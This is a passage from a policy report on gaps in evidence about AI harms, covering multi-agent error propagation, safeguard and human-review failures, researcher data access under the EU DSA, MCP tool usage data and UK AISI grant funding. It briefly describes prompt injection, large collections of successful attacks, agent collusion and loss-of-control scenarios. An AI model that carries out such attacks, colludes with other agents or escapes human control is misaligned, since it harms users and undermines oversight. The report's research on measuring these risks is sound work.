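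Effects on whole societies are even harder to measure. The United Nations panel says that existing evidence consists of snapshots, and that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in public knowledge, civic participation or trust between people. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that a widespread loss of decision-making skill could leave too few people able to supervise AI systems in critical sectors, but they call such effects highly speculative, which seems right for now. Researchers could start testing the idea within a single profession by checking whether staff who supervise an AI system become worse at catching its mistakes.

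### AI agents that interact

When several AI agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. A research agent might invent a figure, a second agent might put it in a report, and a third might use the report to place an order. Agents working for different people may also compete over a shared resource or, in principle, collude.

Researchers can't predict what a group of agents will do by testing each agent alone. Suppose ten agents handle a task in turn and each makes a mistake 1% of the time. The final result will be right about 90% of the time if no agent corrects another, but it could be right almost always if later agents catch most earlier mistakes. Agents built on the same model may catch fewer mistakes, because they are likely to share blind spots and accept one another's errors.

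In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that there was limited evidence of deployed AI agents failing when they interact. They cite a laboratory study in which agents failed to manage a shared resource because each had an incentive to take too much. They also cite a survey of 67 agents in use at the end of 2024, most of which wrote software or operated computers, but the survey doesn't report how often agents fail together. Bengio and colleagues also thought it unclear whether older research on interacting software applied to agents based on language models. The United Nations panel agrees that single-agent tests can't detect risks that emerge between agents.

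Researchers have not measured what share of one agent's errors other agents correct, pass on or make worse. Companies that run groups of agents could estimate this by planting known errors in a sample of tasks and following them through the logs. Each result would apply only to one arrangement of agents, so researchers would need to repeat the test across several products before generalizing.

### Safeguards and rules in use

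A safeguard that works in a test but fails in use can increase risk, because people may take less care when they believe it protects them. Most of the data on such failures come from deliberate attacks. Bengio and colleagues report developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. Another project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks of various kinds on leading models.

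Like other red-teaming results, these figures don't show how many people attempt an attack or how well several safeguards work together. If three filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of those requests will pass all three. But if the same trick defeats every filter, so that they all miss the same requests, 10% will. Companies often layer safeguards this way, so how much their weaknesses overlap matters at least as much as how well each one works.

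Human review is also a safeguard that sometimes fails. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI assistance, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A company that promises "human oversight" therefore doesn't know how well it works unless it measures how many errors its reviewers catch. Some products have no safeguards to measure. In a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, only 3% had any.

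Rules have received even less testing. The United Nations panel identified more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to companies' codes of ethics, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no means of measurement, and for others the only records are of inputs, such as money spent. Several laws are too new to judge. Researchers could compare harm rates before and after a rule takes effect, and ideally compare the change with that in a similar place without the rule, but they would need counts of the harm from before the rule began.

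### What a list of mitigations and a survey of experts can add

Saeri and colleagues collected 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, draft legislation and academic reports. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 of them and general risk management for 125, compared with 50 for monitoring AI systems after release. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't evaluate whether any of these measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

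Researchers can't yet evaluate many of the 831 entries, because the source documents don't specify which risk each one should reduce. A researcher who wants to test "post-release monitoring" first has to decide whether to count frauds, suicides or data leaks. Saeri and colleagues therefore consider matching mitigations to risks a critical next step. They chose prominent documents in English and didn't search systematically, so the counts may reflect that selection more than the field as a whole.

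One of the 13 documents, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), reports a survey in which 76 experts rated the effectiveness of 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The highest-rated measure overall was reporting incidents and sharing security information, which 70–91% of experts agreed would be effective, depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release (70–86%) and outside audits before release (62–87%) also scored highly. At least 91% of experts thought each measure was technically feasible.

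These percentages show how many experts expect a measure to help, not how much harm it would prevent. A measure that 91% of experts expect to help might still prevent only one case in a hundred. The survey also asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. Those conditions are the most likely to fail in practice. Uuk and colleagues chose the measures partly because they could plausibly reduce risk or because experts had already recommended them, so broad approval is less surprising. Only six participants (7.9%) came from industry, where staff would have to carry out the measures.

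The survey is still useful for choosing what to test. For example, experts strongly support incident reporting, but an increase in reports would not by itself show that it reduces harm. A trial could give some organisations prompt reports of one another's failures and check whether they repeat those failures less often than organisations that don't receive the reports.

### Where two international reviews see gaps

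The United Nations panel's July 2026 report lists seven areas in which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February, describe the evidence gaps for each risk. The two sources agree most clearly on four subjects.

| Subject | United Nations panel | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The overall effect is unclear, and new work may not be widespread or good | Little data links actual use of AI to employment, and few studies look at new jobs |
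| Biological and chemical misuse | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood | Tests of ability don't translate into estimates of risk, and chemical risks get less attention |
| Effects on people and society | Evidence consists of snapshots and doesn't follow effects as they accumulate | Few long-term studies exist, and researchers lack records of real use |
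| Safeguards and rules | Evidence that governance instruments work is thin | It is unclear how well mitigations work in practice and whether companies keep their commitments |

The panel's other three areas are the environment, the global supply chain for AI, and whether faster work on single tasks will make whole economies more productive. Bengio and colleagues add several gaps about misuse and control. They say researchers can't confidently attribute a rise in cyberattacks to AI, don't fully understand how AI manipulation works under realistic conditions, and struggle to tell how well safeguards on open-weight models resist tampering.

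The agreement between the two reviews is not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs one review and co-chairs the other, two of the first review's senior advisers also sit on the United Nations panel, and the panel cites the earlier review. Differences between the lists don't necessarily reflect disagreement, because the panel describes its seven areas as examples, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately left environmental effects out of their 2026 edition.

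An "evidence gap" can mean that nobody has published a measurement or that the existing measurements rely on weak methods. The gap on employment is mostly of the second kind. Many studies exist, but they often estimate which jobs AI could affect from the tasks involved, instead of observing who uses it. Emotional dependence and loss of skill have also been studied, but the data leave the cause uncertain. How competition affects testing and how errors spread among agents in everyday use seem closer to being unmeasured. Neither review proves that no such estimates exist, and Bengio and colleagues cover research only up to December 2025.

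Both reviews raise concerns about timing. In announcing the panel's report, the United Nations (2026) warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is conclusive, they may have lost their chance to act. The problem is greatest for effects that build up over years, because they can't be observed in full any sooner. It is much less serious for questions a company could answer in weeks, such as how many errors human reviewers catch.

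### Environmental burdens

AI systems use electricity and water, cause greenhouse gas emissions, and increase mineral demand and electronic waste. These burdens arise even when every answer is correct, and they fall partly on people who live near a mine or data centre and may never use AI. The United Nations panel says that AI lacks standard measurement and reporting of these effects across a system's whole life. Proposed remedies are also rare. Saeri and colleagues classified only 11 of their 831 mitigations as managing environmental impact, and these came from five of the 13 documents.

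Electricity use is difficult to measure mostly because companies can define it differently. Electricity meters are accurate, but one company may report only the electricity used to answer questions, while another also counts the electricity used to train the model and make the chips. Their figures can't be compared even if both companies report honestly.

A complete account would also help to settle practical disputes, such as whether sharing open models reduces AI's total environmental impact. The United Nations panel says it does, since developers can adapt an existing model instead of training another. But free models may also increase use, which would offset some of the saving. Determining which effect is larger would require data on both training and use.

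### Problems in combining the numbers

Even with good measurements of every driver, combining them would still be a problem. If each of the four numbers in the basic calculation is uncertain by a factor of ten, the highest possible estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, though reaching either one requires all four numbers to be at their extremes together. If the uncertainties are unrelated, and each number is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 95% of estimates spans a factor of about 170, which is still too wide for many decisions.

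Looking only at the average number of failures can also hide the chance of a disaster. If ten hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, the expected number of failures is 0.1 a year whether they use ten unrelated models or share one. But the chance of all ten failing in the same year rises from practically zero with unrelated models to about 1% if they share a model and a fault affects every copy. Patients would then have no unaffected hospital nearby. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models already underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and that even separately developed models may have similar weaknesses.

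A developer that judges each new model only by the risk it adds over the previous one can also miss a large cumulative increase. If five releases in a row each raise a risk by 10%, each increase may look acceptable, but the risk rises by 61% overall.

Researchers don't yet have a settled way to calculate the most extreme risks. Bengio and colleagues say that work on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, lacks both detailed accounts of how this would happen and estimates of the uncertainty. Experts also can't say how capable a model must be before it is dangerous enough to require mandatory protections, partly because several modest abilities may be dangerous in combination. AI companies' safety plans typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk, as plans in aviation and nuclear power do. Such limits would be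 of little use until someone could estimate whether a model exceeded them.

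## Why are these drivers hard to study, and what would help?

Many of the missing numbers could be drawn from AI companies' logs. A company can look up how many people asked its chatbot about medicines last week and what the chatbot told them, but it has little reason to publish the answer, and outside researchers can't see the logs. Other numbers, such as how many of those people took the wrong dose, aren't in anyone's logs. To find them, researchers have to study people, which is slow and expensive, and the company may replace the model before the study ends.

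### What companies keep private

Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of record that only developers hold: users' conversations, internal reports of safety failures, the data used to adjust a model after its initial training, and the results of internal tests. Outsiders rely on press reports, old or heavily summarised collections of chats, and their own tests of the public product. Companies' published analyses can also leave out much of how their models are used. In 2025 Strauss and colleagues noted that Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations covered people using the company's own app, but not the businesses that build products on Claude.

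They think this secrecy makes economic sense. A log that reveals bias or a privacy leak can become evidence in a lawsuit, and publishing detailed research can help a rival. Companies that give academics access typically limit what they can see and require approval before they publish.

Companies can give researchers access voluntarily, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it let three outside groups analyse conversations, but they can also withdraw it. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how this happened in social media. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its data feed in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year. A researcher who lost access in the middle of a five-year study could not replace the missing years.

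### The proposal for tiered access

Strauss and colleagues propose a system modelled on the reporting of trades in financial markets. Companies with high-risk applications would supply three feeds of data through a secure connection:

- event logs of what happened in use, altered to protect users' privacy
- system traces, which record the steps the system took between a request and its answer
- model records, which give the version, the training methods and the known limitations

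A researcher could combine the feeds to check whether a rise in unsafe medical answers began with a particular model version. Verified academics would receive samples of limited size. Accredited auditors would see more after signing non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand records much as a court can. Companies that share data and researchers who study it would have some protection from lawsuits.

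The privacy method they suggest for the event logs, differential privacy, adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the results whether a particular person is in the data. It works much better for common events than for rare ones. If each person can add at most one to a count, the usual method at a fairly strict privacy setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That makes no practical difference to a count of 100,000 medical questions, but a true count of ten users who described a suicide attempt could easily come out as zero or 24. The method also doesn't make the text of a conversation safe to share, because someone's account of an illness can identify them without a name. Research on rare, severe harms would therefore depend on the auditors.

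But auditors bound by non-disclosure agreements may be unable to publish what they find. Strauss and colleagues compare their system to the reports that American banks must file about suspicious transactions. The law protects banks from lawsuits over reports they make in good faith and penalizes them for failing to report, but it also forbids anyone to reveal that a report exists. Those rules may serve the authorities well, but they would be a poor model for public research. A better agreement would protect trade secrets, such as training methods, and guarantee in advance that auditors can publish rates of failure and harm.

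Companies could also influence the results by choosing which logs to share. The proportion of Claude conversations about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day than in an ordinary week in September, so a company that picks the dates can greatly change the results. An outside body should therefore draw the sample. A company that has to share its logs may also decide to record less, which is one reason to offer legal protection. That protection should cover only the sharing of logs. If it also covered the harms that the logs reveal, injured users could lose their right to compensation.

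Strauss and colleagues expect the technical work to be easy because commercial monitoring tools already use similar formats. That seems right for the format, but checking the data for private information would take much more effort. The feeds also wouldn't cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers, or show what users did after they closed the chat.

### What EU law requires

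The European Union already has a legal route to some of this data. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as one of these services, under the category "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

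Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data, as Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, which is unlikely to help much with private chats. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, or to assess measures against one. They must commit to publishing their results free of charge, so publication doesn't depend on whether the company likes the findings.

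It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million EU users, and that many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may be able to request data on which news sites ChatGPT cites, but not on how it talks to lonely teenagers. Small companion apps are outside these rules, even if each of their users faces a higher risk.

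Access to internal data has also been slow. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a mid-September conference talk, reported that regulators had not approved any applications. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. The two accounts conflict, unless Vermeulen and Lemoine were referring to the request that AlgorithmWatch filed in the first week of the new rules.

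Companies can also ask the regulator to change a request if they don't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, though the DSA requires them to propose an alternative. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies benefit because the law never defines "data". They can interpret the word narrowly, as summary statistics they have already prepared, when a researcher may need the conversations themselves. Researchers also have to describe records they have never seen, and Bruns reports that the catalogues companies must publish to help them are still superficial.

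The Commission has fined X for breaking the rules. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes how X restricted who could apply for public data, delayed its reviews and set tight quotas. Companies have had to share public data since 2023, but the first decisions about internal chatbot data will be a much better test of whether Article 40 can fill the gaps in AI research.

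### Studying agents without company logs

Researchers can learn something about AI agents without any company's permission. Agents act through tools, small programs that let them read a calendar, edit a file or make a payment. Developers publish many of these tools in a common format, the Model Context Protocol. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an analysis the UK's AISI released in March 2026, covers 177,436 such tools published since November 2024.

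Stein searched two public websites and found 73,338 possible packages of tools. Stein then removed duplicates, packages that nobody had marked as a favourite and entries that a language model classified as not being real packages, which left 19,388. The model then sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or change something. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

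Tools for software and other computing work made up 67% of the total, and packages of these tools received 90% of downloads. Tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AISI did this work in collaboration with the Bank of England, and financial regulators want to understand how agents are changing payments. Published tools can also give early warning. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

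Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A developer who sets up a new virtual computer every morning may download the same package every day, while someone who switches on a connector built into a chatbot downloads nothing. Stein had no data on private tools, found download figures for only about a quarter of the tools studied, and assumed that each download meant one use of every tool in the package.

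Company logs can show a very different mix of uses from public download data. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with the browser made by the AI company Perplexity, where five of the six authors worked. By Stein's comparison, computing and mathematical work accounted for about 30% of requests to Perplexity's agent but 92% of downloads of public tools. The two studies sorted tasks differently, but most of the gap probably comes from who was counted, since programmers download tools and a much wider public uses a browser.

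The method may also become less useful. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent can use a browser to book a train or to install malware, and the download figures are the same either way. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents write their own tools as they need them. For now it is an easy way to find out where agents are spreading, so that regulators know which companies to ask for logs. It can't measure how often those agents make mistakes or how much money they move.

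### The cost and ethics of research with people

Logs and downloads don't show whether anyone came to harm, so researchers also have to study people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (August 2026) examined why AI safety and ethics researchers rarely do this. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from a conference on safe and ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 did technical work, 26 studied technology in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on philosophical questions.

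The participants rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Lack of time had the highest average rating (2.6), followed by funding (2.3), access to participants (1.8) and a lack of collaborators (1.7). Complying with ethics rules averaged only 1.0. It was a bigger problem for technical researchers (1.6) than for the social researchers who run such studies most often (0.7), so unfamiliarity may explain part of the difficulty.

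In the interviews, one researcher described abandoning a study of how people's brains respond to AI, which would have cost about $300,000, after losing a grant. Another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000. These figures come from only two people, and the typical cost difference between studies with people and computational ones is probably smaller, because brain research is unusually expensive. Other interviewees described fraudulent participants, difficulty finding medical specialists, and supervisors who opposed research with people. Some interviewees at companies and non-profits had no ethics committee to approve a study.

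Researchers' attitudes matter as well as their resources. All the groups wanted to do more research with people, but technical researchers valued it less. For a serious current problem, Bo and colleagues estimate that social researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than methods without them, compared with 0.42 for technical researchers. For a distant, less serious problem, the same estimates imply that technical researchers slightly prefer methods without people. The difference between the groups may be larger than these estimates suggest, because people who dislike such research were less likely to take part. The sample also included few researchers from industry.

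Bo and colleagues recommend that funders allow for the higher cost of studying people, and that universities let students have supervisors from two fields. They also suggest that non-profits act as go-betweens, so that academics can use company data under independent ethics review. More money would pay for recruitment and staff, which would save researchers some time, but it can't shorten a one-year follow-up. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", which means adding participants for appearance to a study that can't answer its question. A funder that simply required human participants could end up funding many such studies.

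Ethics is a harder problem when the most informative experiment would expose people to a suspected harm. Some interviewees cited a 2014 experiment in which Facebook changed the emotional content of users' feeds to see whether their moods would change too. Researchers can often reverse such a design so that it reduces exposure instead of increasing it. In the comparison of two chatbot versions suggested earlier, for example, they could recruit existing heavy users and randomly remove a feature for half of them. Losing the feature may distress some people, so the researchers would need to monitor them.

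Companies also constantly run experiments that show different versions of a product to different users. Bruns reports that researchers asked for the results of such tests when the EU was drafting its access rules. These results could give researchers data from random assignment on a huge scale, at little extra cost and without exposing anyone to anything new. But the companies choose which features to test, and they probably record clicks and hours of use more often than sleep or friendships. To learn about those, researchers would have to survey a sample of the same users, with their consent.

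### Keeping results useful as models change

One of the technical researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that studies with people can't always keep up with frequent model updates. Researchers can partly solve this by designing the study around the users and expecting the model to change during it.

In a long-running panel, researchers would survey the same people every few months about their health, work and relationships, and record which AI systems they were using. When a company releases a new model to some users before others, researchers could compare the two groups at the same time. This works best if the company chooses the early group at random, because people who volunteer for a new model may differ from everyone else. If 10% of the panel drops out between surveys, only 43% remain after eight rounds, so the researchers would have to recruit new members regularly and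 check whether those who left were doing worse than those who stayed.

Randomized trials can also continue when models change. Medical researchers sometimes add new treatments to a trial and drop old ones while the control group continues, and AI researchers could do the same with models. They should compare each model's users only with people who were in the control group at the same time, because everyone's habits and knowledge of AI change over the years.

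Shared protocols would let different teams combine their results. Two studies of chatbots and loneliness are hard to compare if one measures loneliness after three weeks and the other after a year, on different scales. Results from tests of models also depend on the instructions, tools and computing budget. The blog of the AI Security Institute (2026) describes a structured protocol for finding out what a model can do, a joint exercise in which several countries tested agents, and evidence that hacking tests need large computing budgets to reveal what recent models can do. If a later team uses ten times as much computing on each attempt, an unchanged model could appear to have improved. Evaluators could avoid this by testing every model both at one fixed budget and at whatever budget gives the best result.

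Repeating the same test shows change over time, but the questions can leak into training data or become too easy. Evaluators can keep some questions secret and replace only a few each round, so that the rest still link one year's results to the next. They also need to run the old and new models side by side at least once, which they can't do after a company retires the old model unless the company preserves access for researchers.

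Findings stay useful longest when they describe how people respond to something that researchers can measure in any model. Suppose a study finds that users act on one in 20 wrong answers about medicines. If a new model gives half as many wrong answers, researchers can update the estimate of harm without repeating the whole study. They should still remeasure the one-in-20 figure occasionally, because people may stop checking a chatbot that is usually right.

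### Findings that could help attackers

Some measurements would be dangerous to publish in full. A paper showing that a safeguard fails may also show how to defeat it. In computer security, researchers usually tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far this practice can work for AI safeguards.

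Delaying publication works well when somebody can fix the problem in the meantime. A company can change the filters on its own chatbot, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model people have already downloaded. Nobody can fix a weakness in human biology either, so delaying publication of a dangerous laboratory method would only postpone the risk. In those cases, researchers can publish the success rate and general design without the details an attacker would need, or use harmless substitute tasks, as the trials with biology beginners did.

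Leaving out details makes a result harder to check, and it gives companies a respectable reason to hide embarrassing findings. For example, METR had doubts about Anthropic's monitoring partly because the public version of the company's report left out evidence. An independent reviewer with access to the full evidence could decide what is too dangerous to release and say publicly whether the public version is misleading. Most of the missing measurements don't need this protection. An attacker would gain little from knowing how many people followed bad medical advice, or how many errors human reviewers missed.

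## What do public research programmes fund now?

Much of the missing measurement depends on public money, because companies have little reason to pay for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant programmes for outside researchers. The largest awarded £27 million for research on mitigations. The first gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each. About half seem to include some measurement, though few seem likely to measure harm to people. AISI also tests AI systems itself. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million.

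The budget and award figures below cover only the UK. They don't show how the US National Science Foundation, the EU's Horizon Europe, or funders in Canada, Singapore, Japan and China divide their money.

### AISI's three grant programmes

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase | £5 million | Over £27 million |
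| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Length | 12 months | No standard length in AISI's overview | No standard length in AISI's overview |
| Applicants | UK organisations, with foreign partners allowed | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Researchers worldwide, from any discipline |
| Eligible work | Understanding or reducing risks from the use of AI in society | Research on AI safety and security | Mitigations for misaligned AI |
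| Announced awards | 20 | No list apparent | 60 |

The Systemic AI Safety Grants came closest to paying for the missing kinds of measurement. When the AI Security Institute opened the programme, it gave the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to cyberattacks as an example of a possible topic for systemic research. The institute wanted the first phase to give an initial understanding of the risks in important sectors, build a community of researchers, and identify mitigations to promote later.

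*Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, which AISI published under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, invited proposals that either addressed a problem directly or improved understanding of it. But it gave priority to "concrete, actionable approaches", which probably favoured applicants who offered a tool or guidelines over those who offered an estimate.

The length of the grants also limited what researchers could measure. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* gave each team 12 months to spend its money. In that time, a team could analyse existing records or run a short experiment, but it couldn't recruit people, follow them for a year and analyse the results. The institute called these grants exploratory and planned to invite larger proposals later. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* reserved £4.5 million of the £8.5 million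 for further phases, but in mid-2025 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page still described only the first phase.

The Challenge Fund could support either measurement or mitigation. AISI's overview mentions both evaluations and mitigations, but in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government promised grants to researchers "with clear, tangible security solutions". At £50,000 to £200,000 each, £5 million would pay for 25 to 100 projects. The AI Security Institute (2025) closed applications on 1 August 2025 but doesn't appear to have published a list of awards, so outsiders can't tell which kind of work it chose.

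AISI normally pays Challenge Fund researchers monthly, after they have spent the money and reported on agreed milestones. A university can usually cover salaries while it waits, but a small non-profit may find it much harder to cover payments to hundreds of participants in the first month. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

### The 20 seed grants, classified

The only complete list of awards examined here is for the first phase of the systemic grants, in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. It gives each project's leaders and title, along with short descriptions of the themes, but no abstracts. The labels in the table below therefore depend on what each team appeared to promise, and they follow this rule:

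- A project is measurement if its title or description promises to find out something about a harm or one of its drivers.
- It is mitigation if it promises a tool, technique, training or guidance that would reduce harm.
- It is both if it promises each of these, and unclear if the wording doesn't settle the matter.

A theme description counts as evidence about a project only if it clearly matches that project. AISI describes one group of projects as "mapping and mitigating risks" in healthcare, finance, law, education, transport and hazardous industries. Applying that phrase to every project in the group would classify each one as doing both, even if some teams only mapped risks and others only built tools to mitigate them.

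| Lead organisation | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Coventry University | Risks of developing self-driving vehicles with AI-generated data | Measurement |
| University of Leeds | Risks from AI agents in telecom networks | Measurement |
| King's College London | How groups of AI agents cooperate | Measurement |
| University of Oxford | Testing and certifying agents that work in a computer's operating system | Both |
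| Alan Turing Institute | How AI disinformation could cause disorder after a security incident, and how to reduce the risk | Both |
| University of Edinburgh | Understanding and improving how agents behave in games | Both |
| University of Cambridge | Risks of AI in local government, and guidance for staff | Both |
| King's College London | Effects of automation on operators' skills, and workforce development | Both |
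| University of Glasgow | Privacy problems with AI in wearable devices, and solutions | Both |
| University of Southampton | The risk that AI will reveal where a photograph was taken, and ways to reduce it | Both |
| Queen Mary University of London | AI risk training for union members | Mitigation |
| Newton's Tree | Oversight of language models in clinical care | Mitigation |
| Imperial College London | A confidential and certified way to run AI models | Mitigation |
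| University of Oxford | Agents that help people judge whether information is reliable | Mitigation |
| University of Oxford | A better decision theory for AI facing hard choices | Mitigation |
| University of Edinburgh | An AI guide to investment strategies | Unclear |
| University of Nottingham | Processes for investigating AI safety incidents | Unclear |
| University of East Anglia | Resilience and accountability in AI | Unclear |
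| Ulster University | AI agents in judicial decisions | Unclear |
| Health and Safety Executive | Safe AI in high-hazard workplaces | Unclear |

Of the 20 projects, three count as measurement, five as mitigation and seven as both, while five are unclear. So at least ten include some measurement and at least 12 include some mitigation. This balance is far more even than the nine-to-one ratio in the narrowest count of machine-learning conference papers.

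Some labels are debatable. For example, it is unclear from the Nottingham project's title whether the team would investigate incidents itself or only design a process for investigating them. The project would be measurement if the team investigated incidents, but closer to mitigation if it only designed the process. Even then, the process would help other people collect evidence, and it might eventually lead to more measurement than any other grant on the list.

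The result also depends on the theme descriptions, because on titles alone only six projects would include measurement and 11 would include mitigation. For example, the Cambridge title suggests guidance, and only the theme description mentions assessing the risks of AI in local government. The projects were due to finish in early 2026, so readers could now check these labels against whatever the teams have published.

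AISI's announcement doesn't give the size of individual grants, but the first phase was worth £4 million, exactly enough for 20 grants of the maximum size. If AISI spent all of it, every project received the same amount, so each research area's share of the projects is also its share of the money.

Several teams chose subjects that researchers have hardly measured. Three projects, at Leeds, King's and Edinburgh, examine how AI agents interact, and another at King's includes the effect of automation on operators' skills. The skills project is the clearest case of measuring an effect on people. Most of the other projects that include measurement seem to examine an AI system or a way that harm might occur. None of the 20 titles refers to competition between developers, products designed to hold users' attention, or counting the people an AI system has harmed.

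### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is easier to classify because its purpose is explicit. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks for projects to "develop mitigations" for risks from misaligned AI. Researchers can look for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out any dangerous actions they attempt, or to design systems that don't attempt them. A project may still involve measurement. Buck Shlegeris, one of the programme's expert advisers, has said that research on this kind of risk could clarify how severe it is as well as reduce it (AI Security Institute).

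The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the awards in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are using the economics of incentives to design rules for deployed AI systems. They are also studying what an AI system should remember or forget.
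- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns.

All three projects count as mitigation under the rule used for the seed grants, and none is designed to estimate how often misaligned AI causes harm outside a laboratory. AISI chose them to illustrate the programme's range, so they aren't a random sample, and some of the other 57 projects may do more measurement.

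AISI's three programmes have a combined budget of £40.5 million, two-thirds of which goes to the Alignment Project. Even if the other two programmes funded only measurement, more of AISI's grant money would still go to mitigation than to measurement.

Some of this money is private. The Alignment Project began with just over £15 million, and new partners later brought it to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia. AISI's announcement doesn't break down the other contributions, so the share that comes from taxpayers is unclear. Companies may be more willing to help fund techniques they can use than studies of how much harm their products cause. AISI says its expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the projects, and such a preference wouldn't mean that companies influenced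 the choice.

AISI accepted no more than 7.5% of proposals in either of the two programmes with announced awards. More than 300 teams applied for the 20 seed grants, and more than 800 applied to the Alignment Project. These rates don't show whether measurement or mitigation is more underfunded. If nearly all the rejected seed-grant proposals were for mitigation, the lack of measurement projects would reflect a lack of applicants proposing them. AISI could settle this by publishing how many of the rejected proposals were for each.

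The AI Security Institute originally planned to open another round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Changing priorities would therefore be easier now than in the middle of a round.

Like AISI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that pays for mitigation research. It runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's teams include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, and people who study how such systems would fit into society. The work of this second group could include measurement.

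### AISI's own research and the October 2026 package

Grants are only part of the government's spending. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its job as understanding the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI and developing and testing mitigations. Its staff built the Zero Energy cyber range and helped run the large persuasion experiments, so it does a good deal of its measurement in-house.

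On 24 October 2026 the government announced much larger sums for security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items totalling £415 million. The labels below follow the same rule as before.

| Item | Amount | Purpose | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detect biological threats and develop medical countermeasures | Mitigation |
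| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Test AI systems, do research and develop technical standards | Both |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Unclear |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences | Mitigation |

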